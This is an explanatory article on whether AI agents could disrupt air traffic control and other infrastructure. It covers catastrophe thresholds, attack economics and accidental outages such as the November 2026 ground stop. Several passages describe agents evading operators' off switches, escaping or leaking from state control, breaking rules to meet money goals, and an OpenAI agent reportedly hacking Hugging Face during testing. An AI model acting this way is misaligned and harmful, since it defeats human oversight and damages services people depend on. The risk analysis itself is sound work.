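# AI-enabled cyberattacks on air traffic control and other critical infrastructure

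## How air traffic control works and what would count as a catastrophe

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which an artificial intelligence model does some or all of the work that human hackers would otherwise do. Much of the concern about such attacks centers on critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as transport, power, water, health care and finance. Air traffic control, which keeps aircraft apart and traffic moving, is one of these services. One view is that an AI system used by criminals, or one with a money-making goal and little supervision, could disrupt aviation or another essential service on a catastrophic scale. Whether that is right depends partly on what a flight needs to depart and land safely, and on how much harm counts as catastrophic. The threshold in published definitions varies by a factor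 of more than a hundred.

### One flight, from plan to landing

Some hours before a scheduled flight between two American cities, the airline's dispatchers choose a route, cruising altitude and fuel load, and send a flight plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. The FAA's flight-plan processing computers check the plan, work out which blocks of airspace the aircraft will cross and when, and pass the details to the controllers along the route. Controllers can do this work without the computers, by telephone and on paper, but only for far fewer aircraft.

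Before a flight, pilots must check NOTAMs, which are short official notices about closed runways, broken navigation aids and restricted airspace. A failure of the notice system can therefore hold aircraft at the gate even when every radar in the country is working.

A ground controller then directs the aircraft to the runway, and a tower controller clears it for take-off. Both rely heavily on what they can see from the tower. When the aircraft is a few miles out, the tower hands it to an approach-control facility, which handles the climb. That facility hands it to an en-route centre, which controls aircraft between airports. In fiscal year 2024 the United States had 21 en-route centres, plus four facilities that combine en-route and approach control. Near the destination, the same handovers happen in reverse.

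Controllers track the flight partly by radar. Some radars detect the echo from the aircraft, while others send a signal to a transponder on board, which replies with the aircraft's identity and altitude. Most airliners also determine their own position by satellite navigation and broadcast it. Controllers give instructions mainly by voice radio, and sometimes by text message. The radar sites and radio transmitters are often far from the controllers, and a telecommunications network links them. A fault in that network can cut off both radar and radio unless a backup line carries the signals.

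Flights also depend on many systems outside air traffic control. Airlines have their own computers for dispatch, crew scheduling and check-in, and airports have theirs for baggage, gates and fuel. An airline that loses its crew-scheduling system may cancel most of its flights even though air traffic control is working normally. Passengers would see much the same departure board if air traffic control had failed, which is one reason vague claims about "taking down air traffic control" are hard to assess.

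### Missing data and false data

Controllers usually know when data are missing, because the screen is blank, the radio is silent, or flight plans stop arriving. The standard response is to reduce traffic to a level they can handle with the systems that still work. They space aircraft further apart, send some elsewhere, and keep others from leaving. An order that keeps specified aircraft from taking off is called a ground stop, such as the one in November 2026. These measures cause delays, expense and stranded passengers. Some danger remains, mostly in the first minutes, because the aircraft already in the air have to land somewhere.

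False data are a different problem because nothing looks wrong. If a display shows an aircraft a few miles from its real position, or at the wrong altitude, a controller may keep directing traffic at the normal rate when aircraft are closer together than they appear. A notice that wrongly lists a closed runway as open can similarly mislead pilots. This kind of failure could threaten safe separation, so it matters most in judging whether an attack could kill people rather than only cancel flights.

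Causing a collision with false data is probably much harder than causing an outage. Controllers and their computers compare positions from more than one source, and pilots question instructions that do not fit what their own instruments show. Engineers also design many processing systems to reject inputs that make no sense, or to shut down when they receive them. The result is then missing data or an outage instead of a possible collision. To do serious harm, false data would have to agree across several sources and last long enough for someone to act on them.

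When ground systems fail, several layers still keep aircraft apart:

- the spacing that already exists, typically five nautical miles or 1,000 feet of altitude in en-route airspace under radar, which buys time;
- backup radios and radars, and neighbouring facilities that can take over some of the traffic;
- manual fallback, in this case control by reported position and estimated time, which works without radar but needs much wider gaps;
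- published rules for pilots who lose radio contact, so that controllers can predict where a silent aircraft will go;
- the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which exchanges signals directly with other aircraft and gives the pilots a command to climb or descend, with no help from the ground;
- the pilots themselves, who have final authority over the aircraft and carry reserve fuel for a diversion.

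No single layer is enough. Pilots see little in cloud, for example, and the collision-avoidance system needs working transponders. But the layers fail for different reasons, and the last two are on board the aircraft, so someone who breaks into a ground network does not automatically reach them.

### Terms for attacks and for AI

Security specialists distinguish office and business systems from operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. At an electricity distributor, OT opens and closes switches on the lines, while an office system produces the bills. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a distributor with about 500,000 customers and 25,000 km of overhead lines as a typical smaller infrastructure target. It models attackers who cross from the office systems to the OT to commit sabotage. Much OT relies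 on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. A PLC at a waterworks might start a pump whenever the water level in a tank falls too low.

Air traffic control fits this scheme awkwardly. An airport's baggage belts are OT in the ordinary sense, but a radar display doesn't move anything. It gives information to a controller, who talks to the pilot flying the aircraft. An attack on the display therefore has to get past two people before it affects the aircraft, whereas an attack on a pump can act on the pump directly.

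Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how a 2022 ransomware campaign against Costa Rica's government led the country to declare a national emergency. Ransomware is the usual tool of criminals who want money, and because locking data makes them unavailable, it tends to cause outages rather than collisions.

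An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or command line, that takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human input. For example, an agent given a faulty program might read the files, change them, run the tests and repeat until the tests pass. An operation is semi-autonomous when people choose the targets and approve key steps, while an AI agent carries out most of the steps in between. For example, a gang might pick a company, leave the break-in to an agent and then approve the ransom demand.

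Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a fake invoice and sends it to a victim. Loss of control occurs when an AI agent causes harm by acting in ways its operators didn't intend and failed to stop in time. For example, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Loss of control comes in degrees, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes mere "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control.

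Misuse and loss of control can overlap. For example, a criminal might misuse an AI agent by telling it to make money and leaving it unsupervised, then lose control of it when it shuts down a system the criminal never meant to touch.

### How large a catastrophe is

The lowest threshold for a catastrophe is in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted on 29 September 2025. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis of the bill gives the same figures. A separate Assembly analysis shows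 that an earlier draft set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at more than 100 people.

In addition to the size requirement, the statute requires that the model has done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition covers an agent that attacks an airport on its own, but may not cover an operation in which a criminal approves the key steps, even if it does the same damage. The law's definitions do not specify how much approval counts as meaningful.

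The law is similarly unclear about which economic losses count. It defines property only as "tangible or intangible property". Ruined equipment plainly counts, but it is much less certain that an airline's lost ticket sales or a passenger's lost day would. Those losses could make up most of the cost of a long ground stop.

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a far higher bar, which it describes as deliberate. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The original version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar figure for "catastrophic risk" but referred only to severe harm to or death of "many individuals". In the 2025 version, a risk must also be "net new" before OpenAI tracks it in full, meaning that existing tools could not produce the same outcome at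 that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost. An outage that a criminal group with mediocre skills could already cause without advanced AI would not qualify.

These harm thresholds are separate from the capability levels in the same document, "High" and "Critical", which describe what a model can do, whether or not anyone has come to harm. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI placed a model at that level for the first time on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It was still applying the framework then, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that a rewrite was under way, so the figures may change.

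OpenAI sets a second threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules. This threshold is a risk of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses from a single incident. It is close to SB 53's, but the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a crash with 40 people dead and 30 badly hurt would meet the law's casualty threshold but not the framework's. OpenAI (2026), announcing the document on 28 May, said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The financial thresholds in OpenAI's two frameworks differ by a factor of at least 200.

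Researchers tend to define a catastrophe using round numbers of deaths or dollars. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale. The top level, "catastrophic", included, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The level below, "severe", covered up to 1 million deaths and financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion. As printed, the scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and the study warns that the different kinds of harm it places at the same level may not be equivalent. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* also starts from $100 billion, but concludes that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for deciding when AI developers should act.

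Two real events show how much the choice matters. Neither involved AI or an attack, so they are useful only for comparing the size of the harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped flights, surgeries and bank transactions, and cost more than $5 billion according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. In the table, the first counts only as a $5 billion loss and the second only as 128 deaths.

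| Definition | People | Money | $5 billion outage | 128 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (AGORA copy) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, property | Passes, if the losses count as property | Passes |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion, property | Passes, on the same condition | Passes |
| GovAI, lower level | None given | $10 billion | Misses | Does not apply |
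| GovAI, higher level | None given | $100 billion | Misses | Does not apply |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | Misses | Misses |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Misses | Misses |

Whether an attack counts as a catastrophe can also depend on how incidents are separated. Suppose one agent locks the computers of ten airlines over a month, and each airline loses $150 million of property. The total of $1.5 billion passes the SB 53 threshold if the ten attacks are a single incident, but if they are separate incidents, each falls far short.

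## How an AI agent seeking money could come to disrupt air traffic

Stopping flights does not earn money by itself, so an agent seeking money would cause an outage either as a means of getting it or as a side effect of trying to. This could happen in four main ways, which differ in whether anyone wants the outage and in how large an outage suits the attacker.

### Four routes from money to disruption

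The most familiar route is extortion, in which a criminal group has an agent attack an airline, an airport or a supplier with ransomware. The group intends the outage, because that is what makes the victim pay. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that experts making estimates for firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million largely agreed that the victim's finances, backups and insurance limit the ransom, and that the attacker's skill matters much less. If a supplier can afford $1 million, the group gets about $1 million at most, however many passengers the outage strands. The group therefore has little financial reason either to cause wider harm or to avoid it. An attack on a single supplier can cause such harm. In 2025, an attack on Collins Aerospace, whose check-in software many airports use, disrupted airports in Europe. A national air traffic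 service is a less obvious target for extortion, since a government may refuse to pay on principle and can send police and intelligence agencies after the attacker.

An attacker could also bet against a company's shares and then cause an outage that lowers their price. In a short sale, a trader borrows shares, sells them, and profits by buying them back later at a lower price. The attacker wants a public and expensive outage, and up to a point a bigger one earns more. The money comes from the market, so it doesn't matter whether the victim would pay a ransom. The obstacle is the size of the stake. If an outage lowered an airline's share price by 5%, for example, the attacker would need a $40 million position before the attack to earn $2 million. Leverage would reduce the stake, but the trade would still leave records with a broker, and investigators would probably look for such trades. The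 price may also barely move if investors expect flights to resume within a day or two. Short selling is probably less practical than extortion, but it gives an attacker the most reason to make the outage larger.

Theft can cause an outage that nobody intends. For example, an agent might take over an airline's servers for their computing power and overload the crew-scheduling system that runs on the same machines. A thief has good reason to avoid this, because an outage draws attention and ends the theft. But the victim may cause an outage by disconnecting its own systems until it knows how far the intruder got. Someone could also give an agent a legitimate money-making goal and too much freedom, and in experiments some agents with such goals have broken rules to reach them. If such an agent broke into an airline, that would be loss of control rather than misuse.

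The remaining route is an attack on a shared supplier that spreads further than the attacker intended. A gang might plan to lock one software company's computers, but the attack could spread through that company's connections to dozens of airlines and airports. The gang would usually regret this, because it would have more victims than it could negotiate with and would draw far more attention. It might still accept the risk, because limiting an attack takes the work of finding out who depends on the supplier, and for what. State attackers have also failed to contain their attacks. NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, also hit Russian companies. An AI agent could make such accidents rarer if its operator told it to check what each system does before touching it. Without that instruction, it might treat every new connection as another chance to collect a ransom.

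### The conditions for a serious outage

On any of these routes, six conditions must all hold before the result is a large and lasting disruption of flights:

- a capable model, which can carry out a long series of steps in networks it has not seen before, and recover from its mistakes;
- money and computing power, to run the model for as long as the operation takes;
- access to at least one computer at the target, or at a company the target trusts;
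- reach into systems that matter, such as those that dispatch aircraft, schedule crews, process flight plans or carry radar and radio signals;
- lasting effect, meaning damage that outlasts the backups and the manual fallback;
- failure to detect or stop it, by the victim, the company that supplies the model, and the police.

Criminals can make money without meeting all six conditions. A gang that locks an airline's accounting system may collect a ransom without delaying any flights, so the number of successful attacks on aviation companies is a poor measure of how often an attack could ground aircraft.

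How long an attack disrupts flights depends partly on which computers it hits. Staff can often restore many office computers at once from automatic backups, while engineers may have to reprogram industrial controllers one at a time. Many of the systems needed for flights to leave, such as crew scheduling, are more like office computers, so a quick recovery is more likely unless the attacker has also destroyed the backups.

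A more capable AI model raises the chances of several of the six conditions at once, because the same skills help an agent to get in, find the systems that matter and avoid notice. Guessing a separate chance for each condition and multiplying the six together as if they were unrelated could therefore make the overall risk look much too small.

### What an agent needs to keep going alone

In a semi-autonomous operation, people can set up the servers, pay the bills, restart the agent when it fails and collect the ransom. An agent without human help has to do all of this itself, perhaps for months. For comparison, a major criminal operation might involve ten experienced hackers and up to $1 million over several months.

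The agent first needs somewhere to run. If it uses an AI company's service, the company can close the account. If it runs its own copy of a model, it needs powerful data-centre chips, possibly tens to hundreds of them. A large, freely downloadable model also takes up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, while the main program of WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, took up less than 4 megabytes. In most attacks the model would therefore stay outside the victim's network and direct small programs inside it, through a connection that defenders can look for and cut.

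An AI agent also needs an income. Banks and large cloud providers check their customers' identities, and an agent has no legal identity. In tests published in 2025, agents could operate cloud providers' systems but failed the identity checks. Turning stolen money into something the agent can spend usually involves human helpers, who may report the scheme or keep the money.

The agent must also meet three less tangible requirements. Copies of the agent that work on the same target must coordinate, or they may undo each other's work and set off alarms. The agent must stay hidden, or at least survive when defenders find part of it. It must also adapt as its victims change their systems, although modifying its own software during an operation may break it. These requirements partly conflict. For example, running more copies makes the agent harder to shut down, but it costs more and makes the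 agent easier to notice.

People therefore remain useful to a criminal agent. But the police can trace anyone who rents a server or collects a payment, so gangs have a reason to give agents more of the work as the agents improve.

An agent that escaped its operator's control would probably not last long at first. To survive, it would have to earn at least as much as it spent, stick to its goal, and get around any off switch its operator had built in. These requirements limit how long the agent could survive more than how much damage it could do, because it could lock an airline's computers in an afternoon even if it never earned enough to pay for its electricity.

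### Agents that states might build first

Criminals may not have to develop such an agent themselves. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argued that governments have strong reasons to build one, and that it could then escape or leak.

They first assessed feasibility. For almost every stage of an attack, from gathering information to keeping access to a network, they pointed to AI tools that could already do the work, or nearly do it, without a person. The exception was the last stage, in which the agent decides how and when to use its access. In their example, an agent told to disrupt an election reads the electoral commission's internal documents to work out when the loss of its records would be hardest to repair. They called such decisions the weakest link, and said there was no public evidence that anyone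 had deployed a fully autonomous military agent. They were writing in mid-2025, before OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

According to Dubber and Lazar, states would aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water to coerce enemies by threatening those services, and to deter attacks. An agent could retaliate automatically even if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Fear of falling behind would then push governments to deploy their agents before testing them properly.

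Losing control of a cyber agent would be harder to reverse than losing control of a physical weapon. A runaway armed drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a cyber agent could copy itself to other networks, split its model between many machines and rebuild the parts that defenders removed. Defenders could not be sure they had removed it completely until they had found every piece.

Criminals could get military agents mainly through leaks. Dubber and Lazar cite the Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. The tools then spread quickly to other attackers. They also warn governments against giving agents to proxy groups, which may be less careful. A gang that obtained a military agent would have a tool designed to damage infrastructure, which a gang interested only in ransoms would have little reason to build.

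The claim about coercion is open to doubt, because a government can't convincingly threaten an enemy's power grid without showing that it has access, which tells the enemy where to look. States may therefore find these agents more useful for spying or wartime attacks than for making threats. That would weaken one motive for building the agents, but any that were built could still leak.

Dubber and Lazar respond to three objections, one of which is that AI agents are too fragile to operate alone. They reply that networks are easier for software to interpret than the physical world, because data arrive in standard, labelled formats. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, which were much simpler programs, together caused more than $14 billion in damage. This is good evidence that a program doesn't need to be intelligent to cause indiscriminate damage, but much weaker evidence about air traffic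 control, where an agent would have to reach particular systems unlike any it had encountered before.

Dubber and Lazar also argue that such large models could spread unnoticed, citing several thefts in which hackers took hundreds of gigabytes without prompt detection. They accept that a model split between distant machines would run more slowly, but expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. They argue that states couldn't verify an international ban and that criminals would ignore it.

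### How cheaper labour changes the choice of target

Whoever builds the agent, its running cost will affect how many organisations criminals attack with it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, used a simple model of what an attack is worth. They multiplied the profit per victim by the number of victims, and subtracted the cost of finding a weakness and developing the attack. For a single target, a similar formula is:

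expected profit = (chance of payment × payment) − cost of the attack

The table applies it to three invented targets. All the numbers are illustrative. The attack costs $10,000 when people do the work and $500 when an agent does most of it.

| Target | Chance of payment | Payment | Expected payment | Profit at $10,000 cost | Profit at $500 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large airline | 1% | $5,000,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $49,500 |
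| Regional supplier | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | −$6,000 | $3,500 |
| Small contractor | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | −$9,600 | −$100 |

The airline was already worth attacking, and the agent raises the expected profit by less than a quarter. Attacking the regional supplier goes from a loss to a profit, so a gang that used to ignore it now has a reason to attack. The small contractor is still not worth attacking. In this example, cheap labour mostly adds smaller targets and does much less to increase the incentive to attack the largest ones.

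*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that the supply of skilled human labour limits the number of cyberattacks, since weak targets are plentiful. Many firms have spent little on security, partly because attackers had no reason to target them. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. For aviation, the worrying case is a small firm with weak security whose software or network connections matter to a much larger one.

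Software with few users may also become less safe. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Some aviation software has few users, which has helped protect it, and it would lose part of that protection if each attack cost less.

Unreliable AI is also less of a problem for criminals than for their victims. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reports a weakness that isn't there, the attack loses only about 10% of its value. An airline couldn't accept that failure rate in its dispatch system. Failures matter more to criminals when the target is carefully guarded, because one failed attempt may alert the defenders and ruin the rest.

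Spending more to attack one target doesn't always increase profit. The model in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) compares an attack's chance of success with its cost divided by the target's value. For the regional supplier, a $10,000 attack needs a better than 5% chance of a $200,000 payment to make a profit on average. Doubling the spending raises that threshold to 10%, so it makes sense only if it improves the odds enough. For a $500 attack, the threshold is 0.25%.

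The real costs are uncertain. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype that used about $0.70 worth of AI output per run, at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. It compares this with average ransom payments of more than $2 million, although gangs obtained those mostly by attacking prominent victims. A real attack would cost more than $0.70, because the criminal would also have to pay for negotiating and for moving the money. AI also isn't always the cheapest tool. When Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails for passwords and card numbers, a conventional program cost about $1.50 and the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, though the models found more. In May 2025 they considered some of their attacks still too expensive to use widely, but expected prices to keep falling.

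### Many attempts at a small chance

Cheap attempts also matter because an attacker can make so many of them. If each has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1%, again as an illustration, ten attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one success, 100 give about 10%, and 1,000 give about 63%. At $10,000 each, 1,000 attempts would cost $10 million, which is more than most gangs could spend. At $500 each, they would cost $500,000.

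The assumption of independence is weak because a thousand attempts with the same agent share the same strengths and blind spots. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent's approach can never work and a 10% chance that it can, in which case each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is now only about 10%. If the approach can work, the attacker can expect around ten successes. Serious incidents would then be rarer than the simple formula implies, but several organisations might fail together, which is worse for a transport network.

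Defenders also react to the first few attempts. The AI company may close the attacker's account, a software supplier may fix the weakness, and airlines may warn each other, all of which make later attempts less likely to succeed. An early success can also make later attempts more likely to succeed, as when a break-in at one supplier gives the attacker a way into its customers' systems.

A figure like 63% also depends on what counts as a success. If it means getting into one company's network, 0.1% may be too low for a poorly defended firm. If it means meeting all six conditions and grounding a country's flights, nobody knows the right value of p, and there may not be 1,000 separate chances. In the United States, for example, there are only about 25 en-route facilities, and they share many systems. The repeated-attempts argument therefore applies much better to the thousands of companies connected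 to aviation than to air traffic control.

### Whether criminals would hold back

One objection is that criminals avoid attacks that governments cannot ignore. A gang wants to collect its ransom and be free to attack again, but grounding a country's flights is likely to attract police, intelligence agencies and perhaps the military. Murphy and Stone think the threat of criminal penalties deters more attacks than a purely economic model would predict, and note that police have repeatedly caught people responsible for especially damaging attacks.

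The profit formula can include this restraint. An agent-run attack on the large airline had an expected profit of $49,500. Suppose that a major outage adds a 1% chance of arrests and seizures, which the gang considers as bad as losing $10 million. This adds an expected cost of $100,000, so the attack now loses $50,500 on average, and a careful gang would choose another victim.

An attacker, whether a person or an AI agent, may disregard the likely police response. Many ransomware groups rent their software to affiliates, who do the break-ins and keep part of the ransom. An affiliate who plans to switch groups soon gets the money and leaves others to face much of the police response. An agent told only to maximise income has no reason to consider that response unless its instructions or training cover it. The agent may also be harder to trace, because it could leave fewer signs of human habits.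 Murphy and Stone explain that investigators often identify attackers through such habits, including reused code and a recognisable style of working.

A gang that fears a government response can tell its agent to leave airports alone, and a gang that approves each important step can call off an attack that is going too far. These precautions should prevent most attacks on obvious targets. They would do less to prevent an attack on a small software company when neither the gang nor the agent knows that an airline needs that company's servers to dispatch its flights. Fear of a government response is therefore a better safeguard against deliberate extortion of an airline or air traffic service than against theft with side effects or an attack that spreads from a supplier. It also does little to deter attackers whose own government protects or employs them, as North Korea does with hackers who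 steal to fund its weapons programmes.

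## What accidental outages show about aviation

Accidental outages are the best evidence of what happens when part of the aviation system fails. Researchers can use them as natural experiments to measure how many flights airlines cancel, how long airlines take to recover and roughly how much the disruption costs. Outages provide much less evidence of how easily an attacker could cause the same failure.

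### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The defence contractor L3Harris owns and operates the telecommunications network that carries the FAA's radar and radio signals. It has been replacing the network's old copper lines with optical fibre, which includes installing new routers, the devices that direct data through a network. One site of this work was a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas.

On 1 December, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described the installation to Congress. According to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, he said that technicians first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. On 13 November a technician tried again and had trouble configuring it, because the main fibre line had a fault he didn't know about. He went ahead anyway, and the router flooded a backup copper line with messages, which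 then spread through the network.

The problems began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. MeriTalk, citing the FAA, reports that the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and that older equipment became unstable under the load. The work in Arkansas also seemed to trigger problems at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route centres and at several approach-control facilities. At times, both the main and backup lines were affected.

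The FAA issued a nationwide ground stop soon after 3:36 p.m. and lifted it at 8:15 p.m., according to *More than 10K flight delayed, cancelled Saturday after FAA ground stop* by Yancey-Bragg, Garrison and colleagues. The stop lasted about four hours and 40 minutes, which some reports round to four hours and others to five. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

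About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. No facility lost all its communications, and some radar feeds and radio frequencies worked throughout. Critical medical, police and military flights continued. The outage is therefore good evidence that controllers can land thousands of aircraft with unreliable equipment, but it doesn't show what would happen if radar and radio failed completely.

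Engineers took hours to find the source. An FAA employee helped trace it to El Dorado, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris blocked traffic from the Arkansas and Texas sites, and the network stabilised. As a precaution, technicians also reconfigured about 60 similar routers to switch off the function that had caused the flood.

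### The dispute over the cause

L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy rejected this. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that the new router was sound, and that L3Harris had configured and placed it in a way that made messages circulate repeatedly. Bedford emphasized the faulty fibre line more, and said the episode had exposed a flaw in the network's design.

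Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, said its device had worked as the installer configured it. Cisco, which made the older routers that the flood overwhelmed, said in a report seen by The Wall Street Journal that L3Harris had put the new routers in unsuitable parts of the network and had prolonged the outage by being slow to detect the problem.

In all these accounts, new routers sent older ones more messages than they could handle. The accounts differ on whether the installation, the equipment or the design of the network was to blame, and everyone involved may face lawsuits over that question.

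A second dispute concerns access to the network's logs. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) quotes Duffy as saying he couldn't get them because L3Harris owned them. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if officials could read the logs but not take copies. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate. In early December, the FAA's own finding on the root cause was still preliminary.

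Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack. The Homeland Security Secretary first said so on the evening of the outage, when the investigation had barely begun (ABC News, *FAA ground stop live updates*, 2026). Bedford said the next day that there was no sign of anything malicious or related to AI. These early statements were weak evidence, but later ones are stronger because investigators had by then traced the flood to a specific installation and specific equipment. L3Harris has also described a technical fault, though it would benefit from blaming an intruder if it had evidence of one.

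### Why the counts differ

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, while the flight-tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132. Private flights probably account for most of the difference. Mundo Now's *U.S. Expects Up to 5,000 Canceled Flights After Failure Exposed Air System* (2026) reports Bedford's estimate that about 12,000 flights never took place, 9,000 of them commercial and 3,000 private. The FAA's own figure for major airlines was 9,082, 50 fewer than FlightAware's total.

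Counts over several days are larger. The Straits Times reports more than 18,000 cancellations and more than 1.5 million disrupted passengers. The aviation data company Cirium counted nearly 19,400 cancellations between Friday and Monday morning, or 18% of the schedule, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Airlines Expected To Lose $1B From FAA Nationwide Grounding*. Cirium's count includes flights that didn't depart but were never formally cancelled by the airline.

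The figures for delays are less consistent. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* cites about 7,030 delays, while Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, give nearly 25,000 for the Friday alone. Both figures come from FlightAware, which publishes worldwide and American totals, so the larger one may be worldwide.

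About half of the airline cancellations came after the Friday, even though air traffic control was working again by then. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities, and airlines needed the weekend to move them. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Delta, United and American each cancelled around 25% of their Saturday flights, and JetBlue nearly 45%. An attacker could therefore cause several days of disruption by keeping air traffic control down for just an afternoon.

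### Earlier failures

Three other accidental outages are useful for comparison. In January 2023 the American system for notices to pilots (NOTAMs) failed. In August 2023 the system that processes flight plans for British airspace failed. In July 2024 CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many that airlines used.

| Failure | Cause | Duration | Flights | Estimated cost | Fallback |
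|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ground stop, November 2026 | Flood of messages after a router installation | About 4 hours 40 minutes | 18,000 to 20,000 cancelled over three to four days | Roughly $2 billion to $3 billion (worked out below) | Controllers used the radar and radio that still worked, and departures stopped |
| US pilot notices, January 2023 | Contractors accidentally deleted files | Ground stop of about 90 minutes | More than 1,300 cancelled, about 11,000 delayed | No comparable estimate | Departures stopped until the FAA restored the system |
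| British flight plans, August 2023 | Software could not process one unusual but valid flight plan | About 6 hours | About 2,000 cancelled | £75 million to £100 million | Staff entered flight plans by hand, far more slowly |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | Withdrawn after 78 minutes, but repairs took days | About 5,000 cancelled worldwide on the first day, and about 7,000 at Delta over five days | More than $5 billion across all industries, about $500 million of it at Delta | Staff worked by hand while technicians repaired many computers one at a time |

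The 2026 stop lasted about three times as long as the January 2023 stop but led to about 14 times as many cancellations. The time of day probably explains part of the difference. The 2023 stop was on a Wednesday morning, so airlines had the rest of the day to catch up, whereas the 2026 stop took up a Friday afternoon and evening. Two events are too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that damage can grow much faster than the length of an outage once crews and aircraft are out of place.

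In several of these cases the backup failed along with the main system. The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop* reports that the contractors in January 2023 deleted the files while synchronising the live database with its backup. According to Reuters' *FAA links computer outage to procedural error*, people familiar with the review said that the same file had corrupted both the database and the backup. In Britain the backup ran the same software as the main system, so the same flight plan shut it down within seconds. At Dallas in September 2025, the FAA halted flights for about five hours after several failures in a telecommunications service. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that, according to American Airlines, the FAA had told the airline that two cut cables had affected both the main and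 secondary data paths.

A backup computer on the ground is a weak safeguard if it runs the same software or copies the same files as the first. But these cases don't mean that every layer of protection would fail together, since some layers are on board the aircraft.

A simple manual fallback can work better. Canada's digital system for pilot notices failed on the same day as the FAA's in January 2023, but Reuters reports that staff could still share new notices by phone, fax and radio, and that flights were unaffected. The same methods might not have worked as well for the FAA, because Canada has far less traffic than the United States and its failure affected only new notices.

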